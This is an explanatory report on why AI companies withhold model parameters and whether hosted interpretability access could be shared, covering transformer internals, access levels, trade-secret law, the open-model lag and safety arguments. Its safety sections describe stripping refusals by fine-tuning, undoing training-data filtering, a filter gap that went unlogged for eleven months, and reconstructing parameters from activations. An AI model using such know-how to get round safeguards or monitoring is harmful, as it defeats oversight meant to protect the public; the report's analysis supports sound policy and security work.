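# Why AI companies refuse outsiders access to model parameters, and whether they would share access for interpretability research

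## Parameters, levels of access, and the proposal to share access to internals

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the use of their most capable models through chat products and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Customers send text and get text back, while the numbers that make up the model, called its parameters or weights, stay on servers the company controls. These models are called closed-weight, and this report calls a company that sells the use of one a vendor. Other developers have put the parameters of some models online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama, and those models are called open-weight.

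Secrecy most hinders interpretability research, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Its experiments read and change values during the computation. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial APIs do not give scientists those values. One proposed remedy would let outsiders run such experiments on a vendor's model without receiving the parameters. A vendor might have good reasons to refuse to publish its parameters but poor reasons to refuse this access, or the reverse, depending on what it would have to share.

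### One prompt through a small transformer

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that anyone can download, is simple enough to follow step by step. Like most current language models, it is a transformer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary".

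The model first splits the sentence into fourteen tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers, each of which adds something to them. Every layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has four grids of numbers, 768 by 64 each, that determine which tokens it copies information from and what it copies. The numbers in these grids are parameters, which are set during training and are the same for every prompt. Anyone who has a model's parameters and its architecture (the plan of how the parts connect) has the model. The attention heads of this small model alone hold about 28 million parameters. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

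The lists of 768 numbers are activations, which are specific to one run. If "Mary" is replaced with "Anna", the activations change but the parameters do not. The twelve layers produce about 129,000 activation numbers for this one sentence. Wang and colleagues traced how the model processes the names. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer a set of copying heads away from "John", which then copy "Mary" into the list for the last token instead. In all, 26 of the model's 144 heads perform most of this computation.

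After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's list by one more grid of parameters and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, a step that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

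where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, yet gave it an average probability of only 49%, so other words must have taken much of the rest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, presumably because it asks whether the right name beats every other token and not just the other name. Somebody who sees only the finished text sees "Mary" and learns nothing about how close the contest was.

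Gradients measure sensitivity. Suppose a researcher nudges one activation, a, by a tiny amount and watches the gap between the two names' logits. The gradient is the movement of the gap divided by the size of the nudge:

∂(z(Mary) − z(John)) / ∂a

A gradient of 2 means that raising a by 0.01 widens the gap by about 0.02. Gradients can be calculated for parameters in the same way. Training uses the gradient of a measure of error, instead of the gap, to shift each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers use gradients to find which internal values an answer depended on and to search for inputs that make a model fail.

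Reading an activation shows that some information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher changes the activation and lets the rest of the run proceed. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* does this in GPT-2 small, using a sentence about someone named Alex Hart that stops after the second "Alex". At first, "Hart" is the model's fourth choice for the next token, ahead of any other name. The tutorial then replaces the activation at the word "Hart", roughly halfway through the layers, with one saved from a run in which the surname was Carroll. "Carroll" rises to third place and "Hart" falls to rank 1,920, although the prompt and parameters are unchanged.

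People can swap activations in a model that runs on someone else's machine. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page where people with no training in the field can drag an activation from one run of a model into another. In the paper's example, a model that would have placed the Colosseum in Rome places it in Paris after receiving a single activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The model runs on a remote server, which never sends the parameters to the browser.

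### The ladder of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the ways safety researchers use models into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying, with background information about the model as a fifth category. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The table lists these kinds of access from least to most, ending with possession of the parameters.

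| Access | What a researcher can do | Does a copy of the model leave the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Send prompts, collect the answers and score them | No |
| Logits | See how strongly the model favoured each candidate token, including those it did not output | No |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, for instance to see whether an ability that the vendor suppressed comes back | No; the altered version stays on the vendor's servers |
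| Activations and gradients | Read values at any layer, train a classifier on them, trace what an answer depended on | No, though values from particular runs go out |
| Altering activations during a run | Overwrite or switch off parts of the computation and measure the effect | No |
| Possession of the parameters | All of the above, and also run, change and copy the model without the vendor's knowledge | Yes |

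The levels of access are ordered for convenience, but researchers can change a model without seeing its parameters. OpenAI, for example, has sold fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, which alters the parameters without revealing them. Bucknall and Trager also note that someone can switch off a component and learn from the result without knowing what values it held.

Different kinds of research need different levels of access. Of the 15 evaluation papers that Bucknall and Trager reviewed, 5 used only an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers did: 14 studied models belonging to the researchers' own organisations, 9 studied open-weight models, and 2 combined sources. Even so, the "research API" that Bucknall and Trager recommended had logits and fine-tuning among its core features and left out activations. They thought access to internals might become important if interpretability methods matured.

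The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including its parameters. Grey-box access is anything in between. The form closest to white-box is what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which a user can run any analysis on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy the parameters. In their comparison, de facto white-box access permits every technique that white-box access does, except copying the parameters. That comparison assumes an ideal intermediary, and they call designing an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure an open research problem. They add that users may still be able to reconstruct withheld parameters from some combinations of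 internal values.

Papers define "white-box" access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for full access to activations, gradients and logits together with flexible fine-tuning, which it says a vendor could provide through an API while the parameters stay on its servers. Casper and colleagues reserve "white-box" for access that lets the researcher copy the parameters, and call comparable access without that ability "de facto white-box". A vendor that declines "white-box access" may therefore be declining to hand over its model or declining to let anyone compute on it, and the term alone doesn't make clear which. The stricter usage of Casper and colleagues is clearer because it gives the two kinds of access different names.

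### The proposal for shared access

In July 2024 David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, proposed a "middle ground" between closed APIs and published parameters in a short memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau 2024). Under the plan, many researchers share one running copy of a large model. Each writes an experiment as code and sends it to the host, which runs it inside the model's computation and returns the values the researcher asked to keep. Researchers could read activations and gradients, alter values during a run and fine-tune the model, all without a copy of the parameters. NNsight is the software for writing the experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, is the service that runs them. NDIF initially aims to serve open-weight models, which above roughly 100 billion parameters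 are too demanding for most academics to run themselves. The longer-term hope is to serve closed-weight models too. Bau grants that their owners have legitimate concerns about intellectual property and secrecy, and he envisages hosts with technical safeguards against theft and neutral hosts with no stake in the competition.

### Publishing, handing over and hosting

A call for "access to the model" can mean that the vendor should publish the parameters, open them to a chosen auditor, or let outsiders run computations on the model's internals without receiving a copy of them. People confuse these three requests, and therefore also confuse the objections to each.

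Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can obtain it. Bau stresses in his own memo that the developer cannot then recall it, and he considers this a drawback of openness.

An audit involves far fewer people. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, so that independent experts can check a company's claims about safety and security. They think many of the details should stay confidential, and that part of an audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's site, so that auditors need not take a copy away. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. The audit produces a judgement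 on one company, usually with some of the detail withheld.

Shared interpretability access serves a larger and looser group of researchers, who bring their own questions and expect to publish. Most of those questions have nothing to do with whether the vendor kept a promise. The researchers don't hold the model themselves, and Bau's memo allows for more than one possible host. If the vendor runs the service, no copy leaves its servers. If a neutral institution runs it, the vendor has to give that institution a complete copy and trust its security as much as its own. For a company worried mainly about theft, the choice of host may matter more than anything the researchers do.

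The same objection can thus be strong for one kind of access and weak for another. Publishing parameters is irreversible, which is a serious argument against it, but a company that hosts a model can close an account or tighten a limit the same afternoon. Charnock and colleagues raise the concern that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. Those evaluators are few and see a great deal, and contracts can bind them. A company offering a shared service has to consider what many users, who each see a little, could piece together if they pooled it. Cost is a stronger objection to a hosted service, which needs hardware and staff for as long as it operates, than to publication, because published parameters run on other people's machines.

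Vendors refuse access to parameters for commercial and safety reasons. Parameters are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and a rival could profit from the model or from knowledge of how it works. Someone with access might also remove the model's safeguards or use its abilities to cause harm, and the vendor might be unable to stop them.

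## Why vendors treat parameters as a business secret

The commercial argument for secrecy rests on the fact that training a model costs much more than copying it. Vendors rarely publish what they spend on training, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates how much arithmetic the training takes, in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). It estimates about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released the month before. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative.

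A rough conversion into money needs two more numbers. If a run takes F operations, one chip performs r useful operations a second, and an hour on that chip costs p, then

training cost = F × p / (3600 × r)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is 4 × 10¹⁴ and p is $2. Training GPT-5 would then have taken about 46 million chip-hours and $92 million, and training Grok 4 about 350 million chip-hours and $690 million. These sums leave out salaries, failed runs, earlier experiments and data. Data can also be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded, according to the law firm Sidley Austin in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

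Copying costs almost nothing by comparison. Even a terabyte of parameters fits on one consumer disk and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in under fifteen minutes. Whoever obtains the copy escapes the training bill, and can charge less as a result. Suppose training cost T, each unit of service costs c to run, and the vendor expects to sell Q units before the model is out of date. The vendor breaks even at a price of

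c + T/Q

while a rival with a copy, and equally cheap hardware, breaks even at c. The rival can undercut the vendor with the vendor's own model.

The sales at stake are much larger than the cost of any one training run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, meaning current sales projected over a year, had passed $65 billion by August 2026. At that rate, and with the assumptions above, a training run of Grok 4's size costs about four days of revenue. The comparison ignores the rest of the development budget, but it suggests that a vendor has more reason to worry about losing future sales than about the money it has already spent.

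This is a strong argument against publishing the parameters or giving a copy to anyone whose security is weaker than the vendor's. It is a much weaker argument against offering access through a service the vendor hosts, because rivals would not receive anything they could run.

### What vendors have said about secrecy

In its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, and the methods used to build the dataset and train the model. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but did not explain which details it withheld for which reason.

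By December 2025 OpenAI was giving less explanation. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company's disclosures about its reasoning model o3 question by question. OpenAI earned one point on the 20 questions about training data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can block it. It earned none on the nine questions about computing, energy and related matters. It did not disclose o3's size, architecture or cost to build, and it gave no reasons in those entries. OpenAI said it had raised training compute by an order of magnitude but did not give the starting point.

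OpenAI was more forthcoming about results than about architecture, and was credited for publishing tests of o3's abilities and risks. A rival can learn much more from a model's architecture than from its benchmark scores, so this pattern fits a commercial motive, though it doesn't prove one.

Anyone who reads a model's activations layer by layer through a hosted service learns how many layers the model has and how many numbers represent each token at each layer. Unless the host disguised these facts, a service for reading o3's activations would reveal part of the architecture that OpenAI declined to disclose. A rival couldn't run the model with that information but could learn something about how to build a similar one.

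Vendors guard some intermediate results even when they are plain text. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how OpenAI warned users in September 2024 that it might ban them for trying to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning is not the same as activations, but a company that objects to people reading its model's hidden reasoning may well object to them reading its activations too.

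Vendors have business motives besides competition. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed researchers and reviewed the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They concluded that leading developers withheld training data from researchers because of legal and reputational risk as well as competition. They also found that developers control who enters their access programmes, which lets them favour research that is "less commercially threatening".

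A vendor's concern about "intellectual property" can include both protecting what it owns and avoiding accusations that it took what others own. Authors who sue AI companies often claim that models store their works. Henderson and Lemley note that the companies tend to answer in court that such memorisation is atypical or impossible. An outside researcher with access to a model's internals could investigate how often it happens, and the results might be used in a lawsuit. That would be a reason to refuse hosted access as well as publication, though vendors would be unlikely to give it publicly.

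### Why copyright and patents protect so little

A vendor whose parameters leak may not have the right to sue that a publisher has when someone prints its novel without permission.

Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't cover parameters. It requires a human author, and the Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets billions of numbers, and nobody decides the value of any particular one. The Office has compared people who write prompts to clients who instruct a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to developers who train models. They add that parameters are functional, and that copyright law excludes procedures and methods of operation.

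The best argument that copyright could protect parameters is that it already protects object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes, although people can't read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of source code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas parameters aren't translated from anything a person wrote. That seems right about the individual numbers, but it is less decisive when developers closely shape a model's behaviour. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that developers can make precise edits to particular behaviours, but they think automated learning produces most of the rest.

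A vendor might instead claim copyright in its parameters as a compilation of the training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the contents with some creativity, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting whatever a crawler can reach qualifies. A vendor could also argue that the model stores works the vendor owns, but this would be awkward because writers suing the vendor also argue that the model stores their works.

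According to Chambers, no US court had squarely recognised copyright in parameters by the middle of 2026. Henderson and Lemley describe one practical example, which is discouraging for vendors. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted its Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

Vendors might also rely on a European Union right that protects investment in assembling a database, whether or not the database qualifies for copyright. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover parameters, because they are a collection of numbers that a user can retrieve one by one, even though a copyright claim would fail for lack of a valid author. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* raises similar problems for copyright, because parameters are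 numerical values rather than text in a programming language, and no programmer controls what they are. But a single parameter means very little without the others, so a court might not accept it as an item in a database. The United States has no equivalent right.

Patents are no better at protecting parameters. Sidley Austin explains in the Chambers guide that bare numerical values don't fall into any category that US law allows people to patent. A developer can try to patent a method, such as a new way of training. But in *Recentive Analytics v Fox*, the federal appeals court for patents held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough, and that the applicant has to improve the technology itself. The US patent office has since become more open to AI patents. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), it rejected a blanket exclusion of AI claims and told examiners to ask whether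 an invention improves how computers work.

A patent applicant also has to explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, which a secretive company will dislike. The patent office's appeal board rejected one machine-learning application that disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system generated its scores, and upheld another that named the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and the training method. Developers don't have to deposit their training data, but they do have to reveal more than OpenAI has revealed about o3.

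### How trade-secret law covers parameters

Trade-secret law suits parameters much better. It requires no registration or human author, it covers plain numbers, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. The Chambers guide lists parameters, architectures, private training data and deployment know-how as candidates for protection, along with knowledge of what a company tried without success ("negative know-how").

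In the United States, the main federal trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act, whose definitions appear in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The European Union's rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), closely resemble the American ones. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) summarises the directive's tests in a guide to national laws.

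| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it |
| Value | The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | The information has commercial value because it is secret |
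| Protective effort | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control has taken reasonable steps, given the circumstances |
| Reverse engineering | Not an improper means of acquiring the secret | Lawful for a product that is public or lawfully held, unless a valid contract forbids it |

The parameters of a closed-weight model should pass these tests easily. A rival could run them for profit, nobody outside the company has them, and the vendor keeps them on guarded servers. What counts as reasonable effort depends on the context. Chambers lists encryption, tiered access, monitoring for extraction attempts, staff training and contracts. It says AI requires additions to the usual precautions because users can sometimes extract confidential material from a model by querying it.

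A trade secret doesn't give its owner a monopoly, so under either system a competitor may train an equally good model by its own efforts. The European directive also excludes from protection the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. An engineer who changes jobs can therefore legally take along a good deal of general know-how, but not a copy of the parameters. This may be one reason companies guard the parameters so closely, since much of the knowledge that produced them is harder to keep from competitors.

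Terms of use bind only the people who accept them, but under the US trade secret statute, someone who never dealt with the vendor can still be liable for using a secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a thief or from a person who broke a duty of secrecy. This helps the vendor while only a few people have a stolen copy. Once thousands have downloaded it, the information is probably generally known and no longer legally a secret, though the vendor may still have a claim against the thief. If the vendor deliberately publishes the parameters, they stop being a secret immediately.

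### Whether outside access forfeits protection

A vendor might object that a secret shown to outsiders is no longer a secret. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* gives this some support. It says trade-secret protection could be particularly effective for elements such as parameters when outsiders have no direct access to the AI system and see only its output. A service that lets researchers read activations shows them more than the output.

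Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement normally leaves trade secret protection intact, so the objection is wrong as a general claim. Both legal systems require reasonable measures, which is a lower standard than total isolation. The American definition of misappropriation covers people who acquired a secret "under circumstances giving rise to a duty to maintain the secrecy", words that would be unnecessary if every disclosure to an outsider destroyed the secret. The European directive's preamble describes trade secrets as important for protecting exchanges of knowledge between businesses and research institutions, and EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, lists breach of a confidentiality agreement among the unlawful uses. Under the preamble, an auditor who lawfully acquires a secret during a statutory audit can still owe a duty of confidentiality.

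Confidentiality conflicts with researchers' desire to publish. An agreement that covered everything they saw would protect the vendor but make the service nearly useless. The agreement could instead keep the parameters secret and let researchers publish their findings and an agreed selection of activation values. European law seems to leave room for this. Information counts as secret if it is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", in the wording that WIPO reproduces. Publishing a few thousand activations from one prompt doesn't make the full set of parameters generally known.

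Reverse engineering is a more serious legal problem for vendors. Suppose a researcher lawfully collects many internal values and uses them to work out some of the withheld parameters. The U.S. Code's definition of "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering. The vendor may therefore have no case if the researcher promised nothing, but its position is much stronger if the researcher agreed to keep what they learned confidential. It is less clear how the U.S. definition applies to a promise not to reverse-engineer that carries no duty of secrecy. The European directive is clearer, because its preamble treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as legitimate "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though national or EU law can limit such agreements.

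It is uncertain how far a vendor can rely on contracts in the United States. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had enforced its terms of use in court by the end of 2024; companies had done little more than suspend accounts. Contract claims arise under state law, and some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley consider terms that restrain competitors even weaker, and they expect limited help from the federal laws against hacking and against circumventing copy protection. The rule that lets copyright override state law does not apply to the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which is a federal statute. Vendors therefore have a good reason to include a duty of secrecy in their agreements, as well as a list of forbidden uses.

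Even a strong agreement binds only the people who sign it. If the vendor lets researchers publish their raw activations, someone who never signed it can download them, combine them with other people's data and try to reconstruct part of the model without stealing anything or breaking a promise. A contract can't prevent this, so a host would have to limit what leaves the service.

The risk therefore depends largely on how the service works. A vendor that admits known researchers under signed agreements, logs what they do and restricts exports is taking the sort of measures courts would expect. A vendor that let anybody read internals after clicking through a page of terms would have a much weaker claim to have protected its secret, and a competitor could register. If a neutral host ran the service, the vendor would be disclosing the secret itself to the host, and would need a binding agreement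 with the host as well as with the researchers.

Vendors already accept some of this risk by selling output to the public. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* that competitors are getting better at reverse-engineering opaque systems. It advises companies to add technical access controls and contracts to whatever protection trade secrets and patents provide. A company that can do this for paying customers can presumably do it for a few hundred researchers, though the researchers would receive more revealing data.

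### How long the secret stays valuable

The commercial case for secrecy is weaker if rivals can build something nearly as good within a few months. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

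By this method the average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. The 5% rule favors open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

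Other measurements point to a somewhat longer lag. In the autumn of 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Epoch also thinks its own figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and vendors don't always release their best models. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap at three to seven months since early 2025. It also criticizes standard tests for running coding tasks without the software, such as Claude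 Code, that developers train their models to use. Taken together, these sources seem to support an estimate of four to eight months.

A lead of that length can still be worth a great deal. At its reported rate of sales, Anthropic takes in about $22 billion in four months. A rival with a stolen copy wouldn't capture all of that, but even a small share would pay for several training runs at the prices assumed earlier. The lag also reflects how fast others catch up while the parameters stay secret, and it would fall to zero if vendors published each new model's parameters on the day of release. The short lag therefore shows that the value of any one model's parameters falls quickly, not that secrecy is pointless.

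Followers also seem to need far less computing than leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. The two models score within two points of each other on the index. By the earlier formula, the computing cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5 and $92 million for GPT-5. The ratio is rough because the GPT-5 figure is speculative and the scores have wide margins of error. Some followers may also have saved effort by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Still, secrecy appears to deny competitors only part of what they would save by copying a model, because they can get much of that saving by training a comparable one a little later.

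### Companies that publish parameters

Some companies publish parameters and stay in business, often by giving away one model and selling another. OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and two days later released the closed GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch's index. Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but offered the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only through an API. These companies seem willing to publish a model when they keep a better one closed, so their releases are weak evidence that they would publish the better one.

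Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai go further and publish some of the best open-weight models. Customers can then buy access to the same models elsewhere. When Epoch tested Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, it ran some of the tests through Fireworks and Together, which rent out access to models other firms have trained. Those hosts have no training costs to recover, so they are in the position of the rival who breaks even at c. Moonshot and Z.ai evidently accept this. Their training costs are also much lower, if Epoch's estimates are roughly right, and a company that spent eight million dollars on a run can more easily afford to give away the result than one that spent several hundred million. Quality is also less of an obstacle for free models than it once was. Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

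Anthropic kept selling anyway, so customers must be paying for something besides the model's ability to do the work. Part of it is surely the months of lead, and another part is computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A rival with a copied model therefore still has to find the chips to run it. Henderson and Lemley wondered in 2024 what vendors really sell beyond access to computing. Vendors also benefit from products that people already use every day, private data and experienced staff, none of which comes with a copy of the parameters.

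If this is right, vendors lose less from a leak than the simple comparison of training and copying costs suggests. Publishing the parameters could still be unwise, because a company would permanently give up one of its several advantages.

If the value of a model's parameters falls within months, a vendor could reduce its commercial risk by giving researchers hosted access to an older model and keeping the newest one closed. By April 2026 anyone could download a model that matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so a competitor would have gained little by partially reconstructing GPT-5. Researchers could study a system that many people had used, which they can't do with a similar open-weight model.

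One commercial objection to that compromise is that vendors may carry an architecture or a training method over from one model to the next, so rivals would learn something about the new model from the old one's internals. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens, because vendors disclose little about their architectures or training methods. The other objection is the shortage of computing power. A vendor can't serve customers with chips that researchers are using, and the more its advantage depends on having chips when others don't, the more it gives up by offering a free or subsidised service. It could address the shortage with quotas and fees, or by offering a smaller model, without keeping its internals closed to everyone.

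## The safety reasons vendors give

The safety case for secrecy is that a company can't take back parameters once it has published them. People who hold the parameters can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can no longer monitor their use or cut them off by closing their accounts. The harm they could do grows as models become more capable, so opening an older model instead of the newest would usually reduce a vendor's safety risk as well as its commercial risk.

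OpenAI set out much of this case in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release of two open-weight models. The company acknowledged that attackers could train the models further to stop them from refusing dangerous requests or to make them better at causing harm. OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or "revoke access". It published the parameters anyway because its tests suggested that the models were not capable enough to justify keeping them closed.

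### Why nobody can recall a published model

The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, is about 61 gibibytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. To withdraw it, OpenAI would have to find and delete every copy.

After Stability AI published the parameters of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, people used the model to make deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. Bau gives this as his example of a release that went wrong, because so many people had copied the model that Stability AI had no practical way to stop the abuse. The company could take down its download page, but the copies would remain. It could train a safer successor, but the people making abusive images would have no reason to switch. Stricter licence terms wouldn't deter anyone already willing to break the criminal law. If Stability AI had kept the parameters and run the generator as a service, it could have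 blocked prompts, checked images and closed accounts. Some users would have got around these measures, but the company could have kept improving them.

The case is good evidence that release is irreversible and that serious harm can follow. It is weaker evidence of how much harm secrecy would have prevented, since abusers might have used another generator.

A company cannot recall parameters once it releases them, so its safety assessment has to be right the first time and has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. A vendor that hosts its model can correct a mistake, but only after noticing it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters against biological misuse blocked nothing in the traffic from contractors who rate its models' answers. About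 50,000 people had this access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse. If the parameters had been published, it would have had no transcripts to search. The gap lasted eleven months, partly because the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

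### Safeguards and monitoring after release

Some safeguards come from training, such as a model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. A person who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the separate programs and weaken the trained refusals with further training.

Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, run as separate programs, that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 goes only to invited organisations. According to rud.is, the parameters are identical. Anyone who obtained Fable 5's parameters would therefore also have Mythos 5.

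Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model learns less of it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that a sophisticated attacker with the parameters could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning the model.

Monitoring matters most when misuse takes a long time. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On a hosted service, this person would have to get past the filters repeatedly without attracting attention, whereas with a private copy they could take as long as they liked. Anthropic admits it may be wrong and that somebody might get a usable plan in a single session, in which case monitoring would help less.

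Monitoring hosted models does catch people who misuse them. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse from the previous nine months. The people responsible included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda, according to the broadcaster WDBO, and one user had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Anthropic has also found some attacks only by comparing many requests over time, according to rud.is. Because these are the cases the company caught, they are little help in estimating how many it missed.

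### What the newest models can do

The argument from capability became much stronger in 2026, especially for cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's computer, and had a complete, working attack by morning. Anthropic restricted the model's release to try to prevent attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals, according to Fortune (2026). The claim about the engineers comes from a company with a product to promote, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also observed rapid progress. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* quotes the institute's statement that two years earlier the best models "could barely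 complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

The evidence on biology is more mixed. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help a well-resourced programme or a novice develop novel biological weapons. In one trial, experts' attempts at a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more as reassuring. Yet on a test of designing harmless biological agents, which Anthropic considers a weak signal, the model scored 0.60 and people with doctorates scored 0.14. Anthropic was also highly uncertain whether its best models could significantly help people with basic technical training make existing types of biological weapon. The results justify caution about publishing such a model, but they don't establish that publication would lead to a catastrophe.

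### Theft and RAND's security levels

Withholding parameters achieves little if somebody can steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to do so, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defines five levels of security by the attackers each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
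| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying common attacks on many targets |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | A capable hacker group for which the vendor is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An industrial spy or a disgruntled employee |
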